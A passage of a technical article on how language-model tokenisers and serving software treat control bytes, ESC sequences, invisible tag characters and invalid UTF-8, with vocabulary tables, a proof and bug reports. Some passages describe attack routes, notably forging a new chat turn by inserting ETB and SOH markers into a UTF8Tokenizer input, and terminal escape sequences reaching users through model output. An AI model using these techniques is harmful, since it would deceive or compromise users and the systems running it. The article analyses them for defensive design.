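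Tab, line feed and carriage return count as white space, so GPT-2's tokeniser cannot merge them with the code around them. OpenAI relaxed this in cl100k, the tokeniser of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Its splitting pattern lets a single tab or punctuation mark join the word after it, and lets line breaks join the punctuation before them. This suits program code, where many lines end with the same few symbols. Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen extended the cl100k vocabulary, and Zai and Klampanos (2026) list Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 among the models that use this kind of pattern.

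Land and Bartolo searched the vocabularies of many open models for tokens that the models had barely seen in training. Several of the tokens they list contain control characters.

| Token | Where it occurs | Control characters |
|---|---|---|
| Tab, then `TokenNameIdentifier` | cl100k | Tab |
| `;`, then two carriage returns and a line feed | Llama 3 70B | Carriage return, line feed |
| `});`, then a carriage return | Mistral 7B v0.3 | Carriage return |
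| `];`, then a carriage return | Mixtral 8x7B, also from Mistral | Carriage return |

The two Mistral vocabularies use byte fallback, a different design that the next section covers, but merging has the same effect in both. Carriage returns at the ends of code lines probably come from files written on Windows.

None of these four tokens contains ESC. Both GPT-2's pattern and cl100k's would allow a token for `ESC[`, and whether a vocabulary has one depends on how much coloured terminal output its training text contained. One large terminal log could plausibly be enough. For StarCoder2, an open model for code, Land and Bartolo traced several long tokens to a single document in the tokeniser's training data, a Java example that repeated the same filler text. A reader can check for an `ESC[` token by searching a GPT-2-style vocabulary file for `ě[`, or a tiktoken file for `G1s=`.

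Merging can also build tokens from invisible format characters. In the vocabulary of Cohere's Command R, Land and Bartolo found several tokens made of parts of the English flag emoji, which Unicode encodes as a black flag followed by invisible tag characters. They traced these tokens to a program for extracting text from Wikipedia that converted pictures of the flag into emoji. The tokeniser's designers probably never meant to include tag characters, but BPE merges frequent sequences, and these characters were frequent in the training text.

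### Why designers keep these bytes

A coding assistant that edits a file has to reproduce the unedited parts exactly. If the tokeniser dropped the carriage returns from a Windows file, every line would differ from the original, and a version-control program could show them all as changed. Tabs matter even more in some formats, such as the files read by the build tool Make, which by default requires a tab at the start of each command line.

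ESC also has legitimate uses. A developer may ask a model why a log file garbles the screen, or whether it contains an attack like those in the previous section. Without ESC, the model would receive only fragments such as `[1m` and would have to infer what was missing. In some data, every byte matters. *Binary BPE* (2025) applies byte-pair encoding to executable programs, where null bytes are ordinary data, and its vocabulary adds 65,273 merges to the 256 bytes.

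A lossless tokeniser preserves only the text that reaches it. GPT-2's vocabulary has tokens for tabs and carriage returns, but Land and Bartolo found signs that neither character appeared in the model's training text. They suspect that OpenAI cleaned the training text differently from the text that users later entered, and they advise developers to treat carriage returns the same way at every stage.

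Removing control bytes would also free very little vocabulary space. The single-byte tokens for all the ASCII control characters except tab, line feed and carriage return take up 0.06% of GPT-2's vocabulary and 0.02% of Llama 3's. Removing the C1 controls would free no space, because UTF-8 needs their bytes for other characters. For example, CSI is encoded as C2 9B, but the pound sign also uses C2 and the Cyrillic Л also uses 9B.

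Some vocabularies leave out bytes but still include every control byte. Land and Bartolo found vocabularies with exactly the 243 byte values that valid UTF-8 can contain, and none of the 13 missing values is part of a control character. Many other vocabularies keep all 256 values. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) examined four models, including Qwen3.8, and divided their byte tokens into 128 for ASCII, 115 for the rest of valid UTF-8, and 13 that the models had never encountered.

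Besides the thirteen bytes, StarCoder2's vocabulary also lacks F1, which text can contain, so its tokeniser replaces that byte with the special token that marks the end of a text. This does little harm because F1 begins only the characters from U+40000 to U+7FFFF, and Unicode has so far assigned none in that range. If 1B were missing instead, the tokeniser would insert an end-of-text token at every colour change in a terminal log.

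## How do other tokeniser designs treat control characters?

Byte-level BPE preserves any text it receives. Other tokenisers delete some characters, replace them with an "unknown" token, or use them for another purpose as well, and these choices affect what the model can write. The word "stop" with an ESC in the middle (the five bytes 73 74 1B 6F 70) is enough to compare them. A terminal would typically treat the "o" as part of a command and show "stp". GPT-2's tokeniser keeps all five bytes, as `st`, ESC (token 215) and `op`.

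Invisible text needs a second test character. The tag character for a capital A is U+E0041, or F3 A0 81 81 in UTF-8.

### WordPiece, as in BERT

BERT, which Google released in 2018, fills in missing words in a text, and developers use it mostly for search and classification. A cleaning step rewrites text before BERT's tokeniser, WordPiece, processes it. Hugging Face, whose software many developers use to run open models, has a Rust version of this step. docs.rs' *bert.rs* deletes NUL, the replacement character U+FFFD, and every code point in Unicode's control, format, private-use and unassigned categories, except tab, line feed and carriage return, which it replaces with spaces.

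This step removes ESC because it is a control character, so WordPiece receives the ordinary word "stop". It also removes characters that Unicode classes as format characters, including the tag character, text-direction overrides, the zero width space, and the joiners that Persian and some Indic scripts need. Variation selectors belong to a different category and survive this step, but the same code also strips accents by default, which removes them.

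Deleting a character joins the text on either side of it. If a control character splits the word "stop" in the raw input, a search for "stop" will miss it, but the model will receive the whole word after cleaning. Any check on the input therefore has to run after the cleaning step or apply the same rules.

Without the cleaning step, a single ESC would make WordPiece lose the whole word containing it. WordPiece looks for the longest token that matches at each position in a word. In llama.cpp, a popular program for running open models, the WordPiece code in *llama-vocab.cpp* discards all the tokens it has found for a word if any position has no match, and uses the unknown token instead.

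The cleaning step acts only on input. BERT can't write an ESC because its vocabulary has no token for one.

BERT can't reproduce a text with line breaks or indentation. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which introduces a Turkish model, compared four tokenisers on 540 files of program code in 18 languages. BERTurk, a Turkish version of BERT, returned none of the files unchanged after encoding and decoding. Two other Turkish tokenisers returned 49% and 96% of the files unchanged, and the new one, which preserves indentation, returned 100%. *TokEval* (Meister, 2026) offers a set of tokeniser tests, including this kind of round trip, that developers can run without training a model.

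### SentencePiece with a closed vocabulary, as in T5

SentencePiece, a tokeniser library from Google, can learn a vocabulary with BPE or another algorithm. The paper that introduced it, *SentencePiece* (2018), describes a few reserved token numbers, including one for unknown input. The library also lets developers supply normalisation rules, which rewrite the text before tokenisation.

Whether SentencePiece keeps an ESC character depends on the model's normalisation rules. The library's documentation page *Use custom normalization rule* lists `nmt_nfkc` as the default rule set and `identity` as the setting that turns normalisation off. A developer can also write a rule that deletes a character by mapping it to nothing. The model file stores the rules, so two models that use SentencePiece may treat the same ESC differently.

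Hugging Face's `Nmt` normaliser is much less thorough than BERT's. Hugging Face's *Normalizers* describes `Nmt` as equivalent to SentencePiece's original cleaning, and the code is in docs.rs' *tokenizers 0.23.1*.

| Character | BERT's cleaning | The `Nmt` rules |
|---|---|---|
| ESC | Deleted | Deleted |
| Tab, line feed, carriage return | Space | Space |
| NUL | Deleted | No rule |
| CSI (U+009B) | Deleted | No rule |
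| Zero width joiner (U+200D) | Deleted | Space |
| Right-to-left override (U+202E) | Deleted | No rule |
| Tag characters | Deleted | No rule |

The normaliser's code deletes 30 of the 65 control characters and turns four into spaces. It has no rule for the other 31, which are NUL and all but two of the C1 controls. Hugging Face's documentation shows the normaliser turning NUL into a space, which does not match the code. The rules seem intended for untidy web text rather than terminals, since they leave in CSI, which can start a terminal command without an ESC.

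T5, a Google model from 2019 that turns one text into another, uses SentencePiece without byte fallback. The default rules reduce the test word to "stop", as in BERT. They leave the tag character in place, but it has no entry in the vocabulary, so it becomes the unknown token. T5 can't output either character, because its vocabulary has no token for either and no smaller units to build them from.

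A closed vocabulary is effective because it lacks those smaller units. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) explains that T5's 32,000 pieces came from a collection of web pages whose cleaning had removed pages with words on a blocklist. As a result, "sex" has no token of its own. T5 can still write the word with two tokens, "s" and "ex", but it could not write a character that had been removed from the vocabulary.

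Ordinary characters can also be missing from a vocabulary in the same way. T5's developers dropped every web page that contained a curly bracket, to keep program code out of the training text, so the vocabulary has no curly brackets. In the forum thread *&lt;unk&gt; token in the output instead curly braces*, a beginner describes training T5 to write MongoDB queries, which need these brackets. The model wrote the unknown token in place of the opening bracket.

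*GIRT-Model* (2024) reports the same problem in a T5 model that writes templates for bug reports on GitHub. The normaliser removed every line break, and a Markdown comment marker turned into the unknown token. The developers fixed both by adding tokens to the vocabulary. Adding a token for ESC would take the same few lines of code, so the protection lasts only until somebody needs a missing character.

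### SentencePiece with byte fallback, as in Llama 2 and Gemma

Byte fallback keeps SentencePiece's vocabulary of whole characters and strings but adds one token for each byte value. These tokens appear as `<0x00>` to `<0xFF>` in the library's documentation and many vocabulary files. When the model generates `<0x1B>`, the software outputs the single byte 1B, not the six characters of the label.

*Training and Evaluation of a Multilingual Tokenizer for GPT-SW3* (Stollenwerk, 2023) describes a complete vocabulary of this kind, for a Swedish model that covers the Nordic languages and English. The vocabulary has 64,000 entries. Four special tokens and four markers for programming languages come first, followed by the byte tokens, which are numbered 9 to 264. ESC is the 28th byte token, so its number is 36.

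In llama.cpp, the fallback starts by splitting the text into characters and merging neighbouring pieces for as long as the vocabulary has a token for the result. It then converts any remaining piece without a token into byte tokens. The test word becomes `st`, `<0x1B>` and `op`, ignoring the marker that SentencePiece puts at the start of a text. The tag character becomes four tokens, `<0xF3>`, `<0xA0>`, `<0x81>` and `<0x81>`. Firestone and colleagues give a real example from Gemma 3, whose tokeniser splits a rare Cyrillic letter with many eyes drawn in it into three byte tokens.

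This assumes that normalisation has not already removed the ESC. GPT-SW3 encodes a line break as `<0x0A>`, so it can't be using the default rules, which would have turned the line break into a space. But a developer could combine the default rules with byte fallback. The encoder would then delete every ESC from the input, but `<0x1B>` would still be in the vocabulary and the model could still output it. Anyone who tested this tokeniser by encoding an ESC would find no token for it and could wrongly conclude that the model can't output one.

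Generation does not use the encoder. The software draws from every entry in the vocabulary, including many byte tokens that the encoder never produces. For example, the letter A has an ordinary token, so the encoder never uses `<0x41>` and the model never encounters that token in training. The token still has a score, and if the software draws it, the reader gets a normal A. Similarly, a model whose training text contained no ESC can still output one if the software draws `<0x1B>`. How often such tokens come up depends on training.

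*The Languini Kitchen* (2023) reports these duplicates in SentencePiece vocabularies trained on books. Some tokens numbered below 200 decoded to the same text as tokens near the end of the vocabulary. The low-numbered ones are probably the byte tokens. A filter that works on token numbers can therefore receive the two characters `ESC[` as `<0x1B>` followed by either the ordinary bracket token or `<0x5B>`.

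ESC could also have an ordinary token. SentencePiece gives single tokens to the most common characters, enough to cover a share of the training text set by the developer. Stollenwerk chose 99.99% and left the rarest characters to the byte tokens. ESC would normally be among the rarest, but a tokeniser trained on enough terminal logs could learn a token for it, and even longer tokens that contain it. Someone checking a vocabulary should search for both the byte token and any ordinary tokens that contain ESC.

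Banning all the byte tokens would stop ESC in most of these vocabularies, but it would stop GPT-SW3 from writing line breaks, which it has no other way to produce. The model would also lose every rare character, including many emoji and the characters needed for many names.

### Models that use only bytes

Some models have no learned tokens. ByT5, a version of T5, has one token for each byte plus a few special tokens, so it can write the ESC character and the curly brackets that T5 cannot. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) says ByT5 handles noisy input better but is slower to train and use.

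Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *One Byte, One Token*, converted Qwen3.8-27B, which uses byte-level BPE, to this design. They deleted every merged token and kept the 256 byte tokens and some special tokens, which shrank the vocabulary from 248,320 entries to 384. After 178.6 hours of further training on eight GPUs, the model was about as good as the original on several mathematics and coding tests, and 4 to 6 points worse on some others. It was better at tasks such as inserting or swapping single letters.

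The new vocabulary numbers the bytes by value, so the test word is 115, 116, 27, 111, 112. Token 27 is the only way to write an ESC, so a logit mask on that token is enough to block it. In a byte-level BPE vocabulary, the mask would also have to cover every longer token that contains the ESC byte. Zhang and colleagues use a mask only to keep the output valid as UTF-8, and it doesn't block ESC because ESC is valid UTF-8.

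Characters of several bytes are harder, because the model draws each byte separately. In the converted model's output, the multiplication sign sometimes turned into a geometric symbol after the model drew a wrong continuation byte. The slips that the researchers describe led to printable symbols, but some common characters are one byte away from a control or an invisible character:

| Intended character | Bytes | One wrong byte could give | Bytes |
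|---|---|---|---|
| Pound sign | C2 A3 | CSI (U+009B) | C2 9B |
| Opening double quotation mark | E2 80 9C | Right-to-left override | E2 80 AE |
| Opening double quotation mark | E2 80 9C | Zero width space | E2 80 8B |

Models with larger tokens usually write these common characters in a single draw and so avoid the risk.

Byte models remain rare mainly because they are slow. On the same graphics card, the original Qwen3.8 wrote 115.4 English characters per second and the byte version wrote 24.3. The byte version took 29.57 seconds to process a Chinese input of 65,536 bytes, compared with 4.52 seconds for the original. Other projects, such as Meta's BLT and the converted model Bolmo, group bytes into "patches" so that the main network runs fewer steps. Patches change the speed but not the set of possible outputs, because these models still write bytes.

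### UTF8Tokenizer: control characters as special tokens

ByT5 and the converted Qwen give their special tokens separate numbers, in addition to the 256 for bytes. *Back to Bytes* (Moryossef, Meister and colleagues, October 2025) proposed UTF8Tokenizer, which never uses a number above 255. It takes its special tokens from C0 and gives twelve control characters a structural role.

| Character | Byte | Original purpose | Role in UTF8Tokenizer |
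|---|---|---|---|
| NUL | 00 | Filler | Padding |
| SOH | 01 | Start of heading | Begins a message |
| STX | 02 | Start of text | Begins the whole string |
| ETX | 03 | End of text | Ends the whole string |
| ENQ | 05 | Enquiry | Begins the model's private reasoning |
| ACK | 06 | Acknowledge | Ends the private reasoning |
| SO | 0E | Shift out | Begins an attention block |
| SI | 0F | Shift in | Ends an attention block |
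| DC1 | 11 | Device control | Tool definition |
| ETB | 17 | End of transmission block | Ends a message |
| SUB | 1A | Substitute | Begins a tool call |
| ESC | 1B | Escape | Ends a tool call |

An attention block is a stretch of text in which each position can use information from all the others, including later ones. Tab, line feed and the other white-space controls keep their usual meaning, and other developers can assign meanings to the remaining C0 characters.

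This makes some sense, since the designers of ASCII also meant these codes to mark structure within a stream of text. Moryossef and colleagues argue that the characters should not occur in natural text, and that a byte below 0x80 is never part of a longer character in UTF-8, so software can recognise a marker without any context. Each token number also fits in one byte instead of the usual eight, and tokenising was 14 times faster than with ByT5's tokeniser. When they trained a small four-layer model on Wikipedia text, the new tokeniser did about as well as ByT5's, with a difference in prediction error that was within the variation between runs.

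The test word becomes 115, 116, 27, 111, 112, as in the converted Qwen, but here token 27 marks the end of a tool call. A user who pastes a coloured terminal log gives the model dozens of these markers. An attacker could do worse by writing ETB and SOH in the middle of a message, which would end the user's turn and begin a forged one.

Phi-3-mini is open to a similar forgery by default, but its tokeniser has a setting that prevents it. SentencePiece offers the same protection through its list of "control symbols", which ordinary text is never encoded as. *MoganBert-TR* relies on this list because some web pages contain the model's mask marker as literal text. UTF8Tokenizer has no equivalent setting. Each byte has only one token, so an ESC in a log has the same token ID as an ESC at the end of a tool call.

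Moryossef and colleagues acknowledge the collision and advise developers to escape such characters before the text reaches the tokeniser. This works if every application does it, including for web pages and tool results. They call the case rare, which seems right for the Wikipedia text they trained on but optimistic for a coding assistant. They did not test deliberate collisions.

The design also makes ESC a routine part of the output, because a model trained on this format writes one each time it calls a tool. In the paper's example, the tool's result comes directly after the ESC. If that result were a list in square brackets, the stream would contain `ESC[`, which begins most terminal commands. Software has to remove the markers before display, so a user who asks for a raw ESC won't get one.

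Thirteen byte values never occur in UTF-8, which is enough for all twelve roles. Using them as markers would avoid the collision, because no user could type one. Moryossef and colleagues mention another byte-level project that does this, and warn that software must strip those bytes before decoding the output as text. That seems easier than escaping all input, particularly since a marker left in by mistake would show up as a replacement character instead of starting a terminal command.

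### Which models use which design

In November 2025, Firestone and colleagues classified the tokenisers of a dozen groups of models and found only byte-level BPE and byte fallback. The table adds newer models from two other sources. Llama.cpp's code handles Qwen 3.5, DeepSeek 3, Kimi K2, MiniMax M2, Grok 2 and Mistral's Tekken tokeniser in its class for GPT-2-style BPE, and Zhang and colleagues describe Qwen3.8-27B as byte-level.

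| Family | Byte-level BPE | Byte fallback |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-2 and later | |
| Llama (Meta) | Llama 3 | Llama 1 and 2 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | First Qwen to Qwen3, Qwen 3.5, Qwen3.8 | |
| Mistral | Models with the Tekken tokeniser | Earlier Mistral models, Mixtral |
| Gemma (Google) | | Gemma 1 to 3 |
| Phi (Microsoft) | Phi-1, 1.5, 2 and 4 | Phi-3 |
| Others | OLMo, Command R, Stable LM, CodeGen, DeepSeek 3, Kimi K2, MiniMax M2, Grok 2 | |

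Developers have mostly moved towards byte-level BPE. For Llama 3, Meta replaced SentencePiece with a vocabulary derived from OpenAI's tiktoken, and Mistral made a similar change with Tekken. Phi-3 is an exception only because Microsoft borrowed Llama 2's vocabulary. Google has kept byte fallback the longest. According to *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted*, Gemini models share Gemma's vocabulary of 262,000 tokens, which suggests that at least some versions of Gemini use byte fallback too.

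Firestone and colleagues know of no experiment that directly compares the two designs, and suspect that training the same large model twice would cost too much. The choice makes little difference for control characters, because both designs can produce all of them. Only the closed vocabularies of BERT and T5 rule out a raw ESC, and no model family in the table uses a closed vocabulary.

| Design | Can it write a raw ESC? | Can it write tag characters? | What it loses |
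|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-level BPE (GPT-2, Qwen, Llama 3) | Yes, alone or inside a longer token | Yes | Nothing |
| WordPiece (BERT) | No | No | Line breaks, indentation, joiners, all control characters |
| SentencePiece without byte fallback (T5) | No, unless a developer adds a token | No, unless a developer adds tokens | Line breaks, curly brackets, any character not in the vocabulary |
| SentencePiece with byte fallback (Llama 2, Gemma) | Yes, usually as `<0x1B>` | Yes, usually as four byte tokens | Nothing, if normalisation is off |
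| Bytes only (ByT5, the converted Qwen) | Yes, as one token | Yes, as four tokens | No text, but much of its speed |
| UTF8Tokenizer | Yes, and does so after every tool call | Yes, as four tokens | The difference between text and structure for twelve control characters |

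## Why can a model emit bytes that are not valid text?

Most current vocabularies have a token for every byte, but half of the 256 byte values do not encode a character by themselves in UTF-8. The byte 9B, for example, can only continue a character started by an earlier byte. If a model outputs the token for 9B directly after a space, the result is ill-formed UTF-8, a byte sequence that does not encode any sequence of characters.

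A program that decodes text as UTF-8 usually shows such bytes as the replacement character U+FFFD, while a terminal that reads an eight-bit code may treat a lone 9B as the control character CSI and wait for the rest of a command. Firestone and colleagues proved in 2025 that a vocabulary with even one ill-formed token can produce ill-formed output. Their result applies to every model family in the previous section's table.

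### Joining bytes and interpreting them

The proof rests on the difference, introduced earlier, between joining the tokens' bytes and interpreting those bytes as characters. Joining gives the same result in pieces as all at once. With *s* and *t* as any two token sequences, and a dot for placing one sequence after another,

join(*s* · *t*) = join(*s*) · join(*t*).

Mathematicians call an operation with this property a homomorphism. The property holds here because each token contributes the same bytes whatever its neighbours are. *ByteMark* (2026), which proposes a watermark for model output, checked 35 public tokenisers and found that every token number contributes a fixed sequence of bytes. Some tokens contribute only a fragment of a character, and some special tokens contribute nothing.

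Encoding text into tokens does not have this property. In the small terminal vocabulary from earlier, ESC and an opening square bracket become tokens 27 and 91 if software encodes them separately, but token 256 if it encodes them together.

Interpreting bytes as UTF-8 is also a kind of cutting, because the software has to find where each character begins and ends. If a cut falls inside a character, neither side contains it any more. So for some byte strings *x* and *y*,

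interpret(*x* · *y*) ≠ interpret(*x*) · interpret(*y*).

### The proof, and why byte fallback does not escape it

Let *W* be the set of all well-formed UTF-8 strings, *V* a vocabulary, and out(*V*) the set of all byte strings that a model can produce by joining tokens from *V*. The theorem is that

if *V* ⊄ *W*, then out(*V*) ⊄ *W*.

If the vocabulary contains a token that is not well-formed, the model can produce output that is not well-formed, because it can output that token once and stop. That output is in out(*V*) but not in *W*.

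Conversely, if every token consists of whole characters, so does any sequence of tokens. A vocabulary therefore guarantees valid text exactly when each of its tokens is valid text on its own, whatever the model's size, training or prompt. The theorem shows only what is possible, not how often a model will produce invalid bytes, and it assumes that nothing restricts the choice of tokens.

A vocabulary with byte fallback can also produce invalid text. Its ordinary tokens are whole characters or strings of them, but it also has byte tokens, and 128 of those (80 to FF) are ill-formed UTF-8 on their own. Leaving out the thirteen values that UTF-8 never uses leaves 115, and any one of them is enough for the proof.

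Byte-level BPE vocabularies contain the same single bytes, and merging adds longer fragments. *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers*, by Jang, Lee and colleagues (2024), counted 1,224 incomplete tokens in the vocabulary of Llama 3.1 and 2,956 in that of Command R. *Writing-System-Level Tokenizer Adaptation for Byte-Level BPE* (2026) gives two examples from GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model. One token is a space followed by the byte D0, the first half of many Cyrillic letters, and another is the complete letter о followed by the first half of the next letter.

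BERT and T5 cannot emit invalid bytes because their closed vocabularies have no byte tokens. *Byte-level Tokenizers Unavoidably Enable LLMs to Generate Ill-formed UTF-8*, an earlier version of the proof, states that a vocabulary smaller than Unicode must either fail on some characters or allow invalid bytes.

### Decoding one token at a time

As in the earlier example of the Devanagari letter अ, software can corrupt a valid answer by decoding each token as it arrives, and the damage is permanent. The symbol ∀ ("for all"), common in mathematics and in the proof language Lean, has the bytes E2 88 80. Suppose a tokeniser splits it after the second byte, and the model writes ∀x.

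| Token's bytes | Interpreted alone | Interpreted with all earlier tokens |
|---|---|---|
| E2 88 | U+FFFD | Incomplete |
| 80 | U+FFFD | ∀ |
| 78 | x | ∀x |

Decoding each token separately gives two replacement characters and an x. The replacement character is a valid character with the bytes EF BF BD. The program has therefore turned the four bytes E2 88 80 78 into the seven bytes EF BF BD EF BF BD 78, and no later step can recover the ∀ from them.

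In 2023 a user reported missing and garbled characters in Text Generation Inference, Hugging Face's program for serving models over a network. Firestone and colleagues trace how the fix spread to three other serving programs, vLLM, OpenLLM and SGLang, which had similar problems for the same reason. As a later section explains, tools that force output to follow a grammar had a related bug because they checked characters instead of bytes.

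### How serving software waits for a whole character

The repair keeps the list of tokens and releases text only when it ends with a complete character. It uses two positions in the list, *i* and *j*, which both start at zero. The text up to *j* has already gone to the user, and *i* marks a slightly earlier point from which the software interprets the tokens again. For each new token it does the following:

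1. Interpret the tokens from *i* to *j*. This is the old text.
2. Interpret the tokens from *i* to the end of the list, including the new token. This is the new text.
3. If the new text is longer than the old text and does not end with U+FFFD, release the extra part. Then move *i* to *j*, and *j* to the end of the list.
4. Otherwise release nothing and wait for another token.

Firestone and colleagues demonstrate this with the opening of the *Rigveda* in Sanskrit, split into tokens by one of OpenAI's tokenisers. The first six tokens illustrate the process.

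| New token | Text released | *i* afterwards | *j* afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0 A4 | None | 0 | 0 |
| 85 | अ | 0 | 2 |
| E0 A4 | None | 0 | 2 |
| 97 | ग | 2 | 4 |
| E0 A5 8D E0 A4 | None | 2 | 4 |
| A8 | A joining sign and न | 4 | 6 |

The fifth token contains the complete sign that joins two consonants, followed by the first two bytes of the next letter. The new text therefore ends with U+FFFD, and the software holds back both the sign and the incomplete letter.

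A comment in vLLM's *detokenizer_utils* explains that the software needs a little earlier text as well as the tokens after *j*, because some tokenisers tidy up spaces according to the neighbouring tokens. With these tokenisers, the output is not exactly the tokens' bytes joined together, but the difference is in the spaces and does not involve broken characters. Hugging Face's *Decoders* documents another version, which stores tokens until it can produce valid text and returns nothing in the meantime.

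The waiting rule uses the position of a replacement character to infer whether a byte sequence is incomplete or invalid. If the replacement character is at the end of the text, the next token may complete the sequence, so the software waits. If it is in the middle, vLLM treats it as the result of an invalid sequence and releases the text. For example, if the model outputs the bytes E2 88 and then x, the new text is U+FFFD followed by x. The text no longer ends with U+FFFD, so the user receives both characters.

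If the model stops halfway through a character, which can easily happen when an output reaches its length limit, the function in vLLM returns nothing for the last token. Any complete characters in that token are also lost unless another part of the program retrieves them.

The method also fails if an application stores each part of an answer as text and joins the parts later. If it splits the Sanskrit example after the fifth token and decodes the two parts separately, the first part lacks the joining sign and the beginning of न, and the second begins with the stray byte A8. Firestone and colleagues point out that deleting the bad bytes would not restore the letter. To continue an answer, an application should keep the tokens or the bytes.

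Counting in characters caused a different fault when serving the byte-level model that Zhang and colleagues made from Qwen. The model took three steps to produce each Chinese character, and the serving software miscalculated which text it had already sent. Users saw some characters twice when the output was streamed, but the same request without streaming gave clean text. The researchers first had to distinguish this fault from the model's own tendency to repeat itself.

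Browsers can make similar mistakes. *Incorrect handling of invalid UTF-8 in streaming decoder* (Skovoroda, 2025) reports a bug in WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari. The bytes F0 C3 80 2A should decode to a replacement character, the letter À and an asterisk. When F0 arrived separately from the rest, WebKit produced a second replacement character instead of the asterisk. Skovoroda noted that this had security implications, and WebKit's developers have since fixed it. Checking the complete text on a server does not guarantee that a browser with such a bug will show the same text.

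### What the replacement character hides

U+FFFD tells a reader that something went wrong but not what. It can stand for any of the following:

- half a character that the software interpreted too early
- a character that the model never finished
- a wrong byte from the model
- a control byte from an eight-bit code, such as 9B
- a U+FFFD that the model wrote deliberately, for instance when quoting a damaged file

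Once the original bytes are gone, nobody can tell what caused a replacement character. Zhang and colleagues used a rule to block invalid bytes, but it received each token one step late. Just after the model had begun a character, the rule still applied the restrictions meant for the start of a character, so it banned every byte that could have continued the one in progress. Chinese output turned almost entirely into replacement characters, and for a while the researchers thought the model had not learned to encode Chinese. They later re-examined all the scores they had obtained with the rule switched on.

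Replacement has a safety benefit because it turns a lone 9B into a printable symbol, which a terminal displays where it would have executed the original byte as a control character. This works only if the terminal gets the interpreted text. If a program shows the interpreted text on a web page but writes the model's raw bytes to a log file, the log still contains the 9B.

The effect of some invalid sequences also depends on the decoder. The bytes C0 9B are an invalid encoding of ESC, just as C0 80 is of NUL, so a decoder that fails to reject them could produce ESC from a stream that does not contain the byte 1B. A model can write this pair if its vocabulary has all 256 byte tokens, but not if it has only the 243 that UTF-8 uses. Even with all 256, a model is extremely unlikely to write the pair by accident, since the token for C0 never occurs in ordinary training text.

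### How often models write invalid bytes

A model has to learn from examples which bytes can follow each other. To study this, Moon, Oba and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Perplexity*, trained a model of 355 million parameters on 80 billion tokens and tested it at 420 points during training. The training tokens were 10% English and 30% each Japanese, Korean and Chinese. Because the vocabulary had only 8,000 tokens plus byte fallback, byte tokens made up 22.7% of all training tokens and 56.1% of those in Chinese.

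In the main test, the model received the first bytes of a character that its vocabulary lacked, without a surrounding sentence, and had to continue from them. Perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, settled after about 2.1 billion tokens, but the validity of the model's bytes settled only after about 4.2 billion. A developer who watched only perplexity could therefore conclude too early that the model was ready.

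The delay did not appear in a second test, where a sentence came before the character and validity settled before perplexity. Most real output has such context. The delay probably matters little to anyone using a finished model, because even 4.2 billion tokens is only about 5% of this model's training, and large commercial models train on trillions.

The scores at the end of training depend heavily on how the researchers counted. Their main score gives partial credit for an unfinished character:

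*V* = (*b*_c + *p* · *b*_i) / |*B*|,

where |*B*| is the number of bytes in the output, *b*_c the number in complete characters, *b*_i the number in the last character if it is unfinished, and *p* the fraction of that character that is there. One byte of a three-byte character scores 0.33, two bytes 0.67 and all three 1. The strict score is 1 if the whole output is valid and 0 otherwise.

| Characters | Partial credit | Credit for complete characters only | Strict |
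|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 96.21% | 92.37% | 50.47% |
| Uncommon | 95.57% | 90.18% | 32.48% |
| Rare | 95.26% | 89.67% | 30.24% |
| Unseen in training | 86.97% | 79.62% | 33.33% |

A program that rejects invalid text needs output that passes the strict test, so the partial scores are too generous for most practical purposes. But an output that stops in the middle of a character also fails the strict test, even if every byte so far is correct. The strict scores therefore make the model look worse than it is.

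Unseen characters have a lower partial score mainly because nearly all of them take four bytes, while the other groups take three. To separate the effect of length from that of rarity, Moon and colleagues tested 139 unseen three-byte characters. Given only the first byte, the model scored 48.2% on these and 0% on the four-byte ones. Rarity made little difference among three-byte characters. The training data contained only one four-byte character, an emoji of two hearts, and all 43 outputs they inspected contained its bytes. The 0% score is odd because those bytes are valid. Perhaps the model wrote all four after the first byte it had already received.

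A model can also emit valid bytes that do not form the intended character. With a sentence for context, the model completed the intended character in 60.30% of cases. In 51 of the failures, it assigned a higher probability to the correct ending as a whole, but always taking the most likely next byte produced a different ending. All 51 wrong bytes were valid continuations, so a check for well-formed UTF-8 would have passed them.

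Moon and colleagues also ran the tests on ten open models from five families. The table gives seven of the results, including the one for their own model, alongside the tokeniser designs from the previous section.

| Model | Design | Partial credit | Strict | Intended character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own, 0.4B | Byte fallback | 93.5% | 39.8% | 47.8% |
| Llama 2, 7B | Byte fallback | 98.4% | 33.9% | 33.1% |
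| Mistral, 7B | Byte fallback | 96.0% | 49.9% | 23.3% |
| Gemma 3, 4B | Byte fallback | 100% | 35.7% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | Byte-level BPE | 97.8% | 49.0% | 1.0% |
| OLMo 2, 7B | Byte-level BPE | 93.5% | 28.0% | 14.3% |
| Qwen 3.5, 9B | Byte-level BPE | 99.7% | 89.8% | 0.5% |

They conclude that byte fallback helps models find the intended character. However, they count Gemma 3 as GPT-2-style BPE and Llama 3.2 as byte fallback, while Firestone and colleagues classify them the other way round. With the designs listed here, Gemma 3's results contradict their conclusion. Their other explanation, that a small vocabulary forces a model to spell out more characters in bytes, fits better because Gemma's vocabulary is very large. The scores for Gemma 3 also look wrong, because an output that fails the strict test should lose some partial credit too.

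I would not read the strict column as a rate of failure in normal use, because the test starts the model in the middle of a character, and a model with a large vocabulary usually writes a whole character as one token. The results on learning come from one training run of a small model in four languages, and nobody has repeated them on a larger model.

Zhang and colleagues asked the original Qwen3.8-27B to copy a list of 12,126 Chinese characters twice, including rare ones, and found no invalid UTF-8 in the 24,252 characters. The model always chose its most likely token, which makes invalid output less likely, and it rarely needs byte tokens for Chinese. Their byte-level version sometimes produced invalid sequences when it sampled tokens at random without the blocking rule.

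### Pairs of incomplete tokens

Moon and colleagues suspect that an attacker could trigger a run of invalid bytes by putting rare characters in a prompt, but they did not test this. The closest experiment, by Jang and colleagues in 2024, used valid text that a tokeniser splits in an awkward place.

The Japanese character ミ has the bytes E3 83 9F. In the phrase サーミ能, one tokeniser puts the first two bytes at the end of one token and the third at the start of the next. Jang and colleagues searched for pairs of such tokens that join characters from different scripts, which a model would hardly ever have seen together. They used only tokens that seemed well trained, to avoid failures caused by tokens a model had barely seen. They asked five models to repeat each phrase in three kinds of prompt, and counted a failure only if a model got it wrong in all three.

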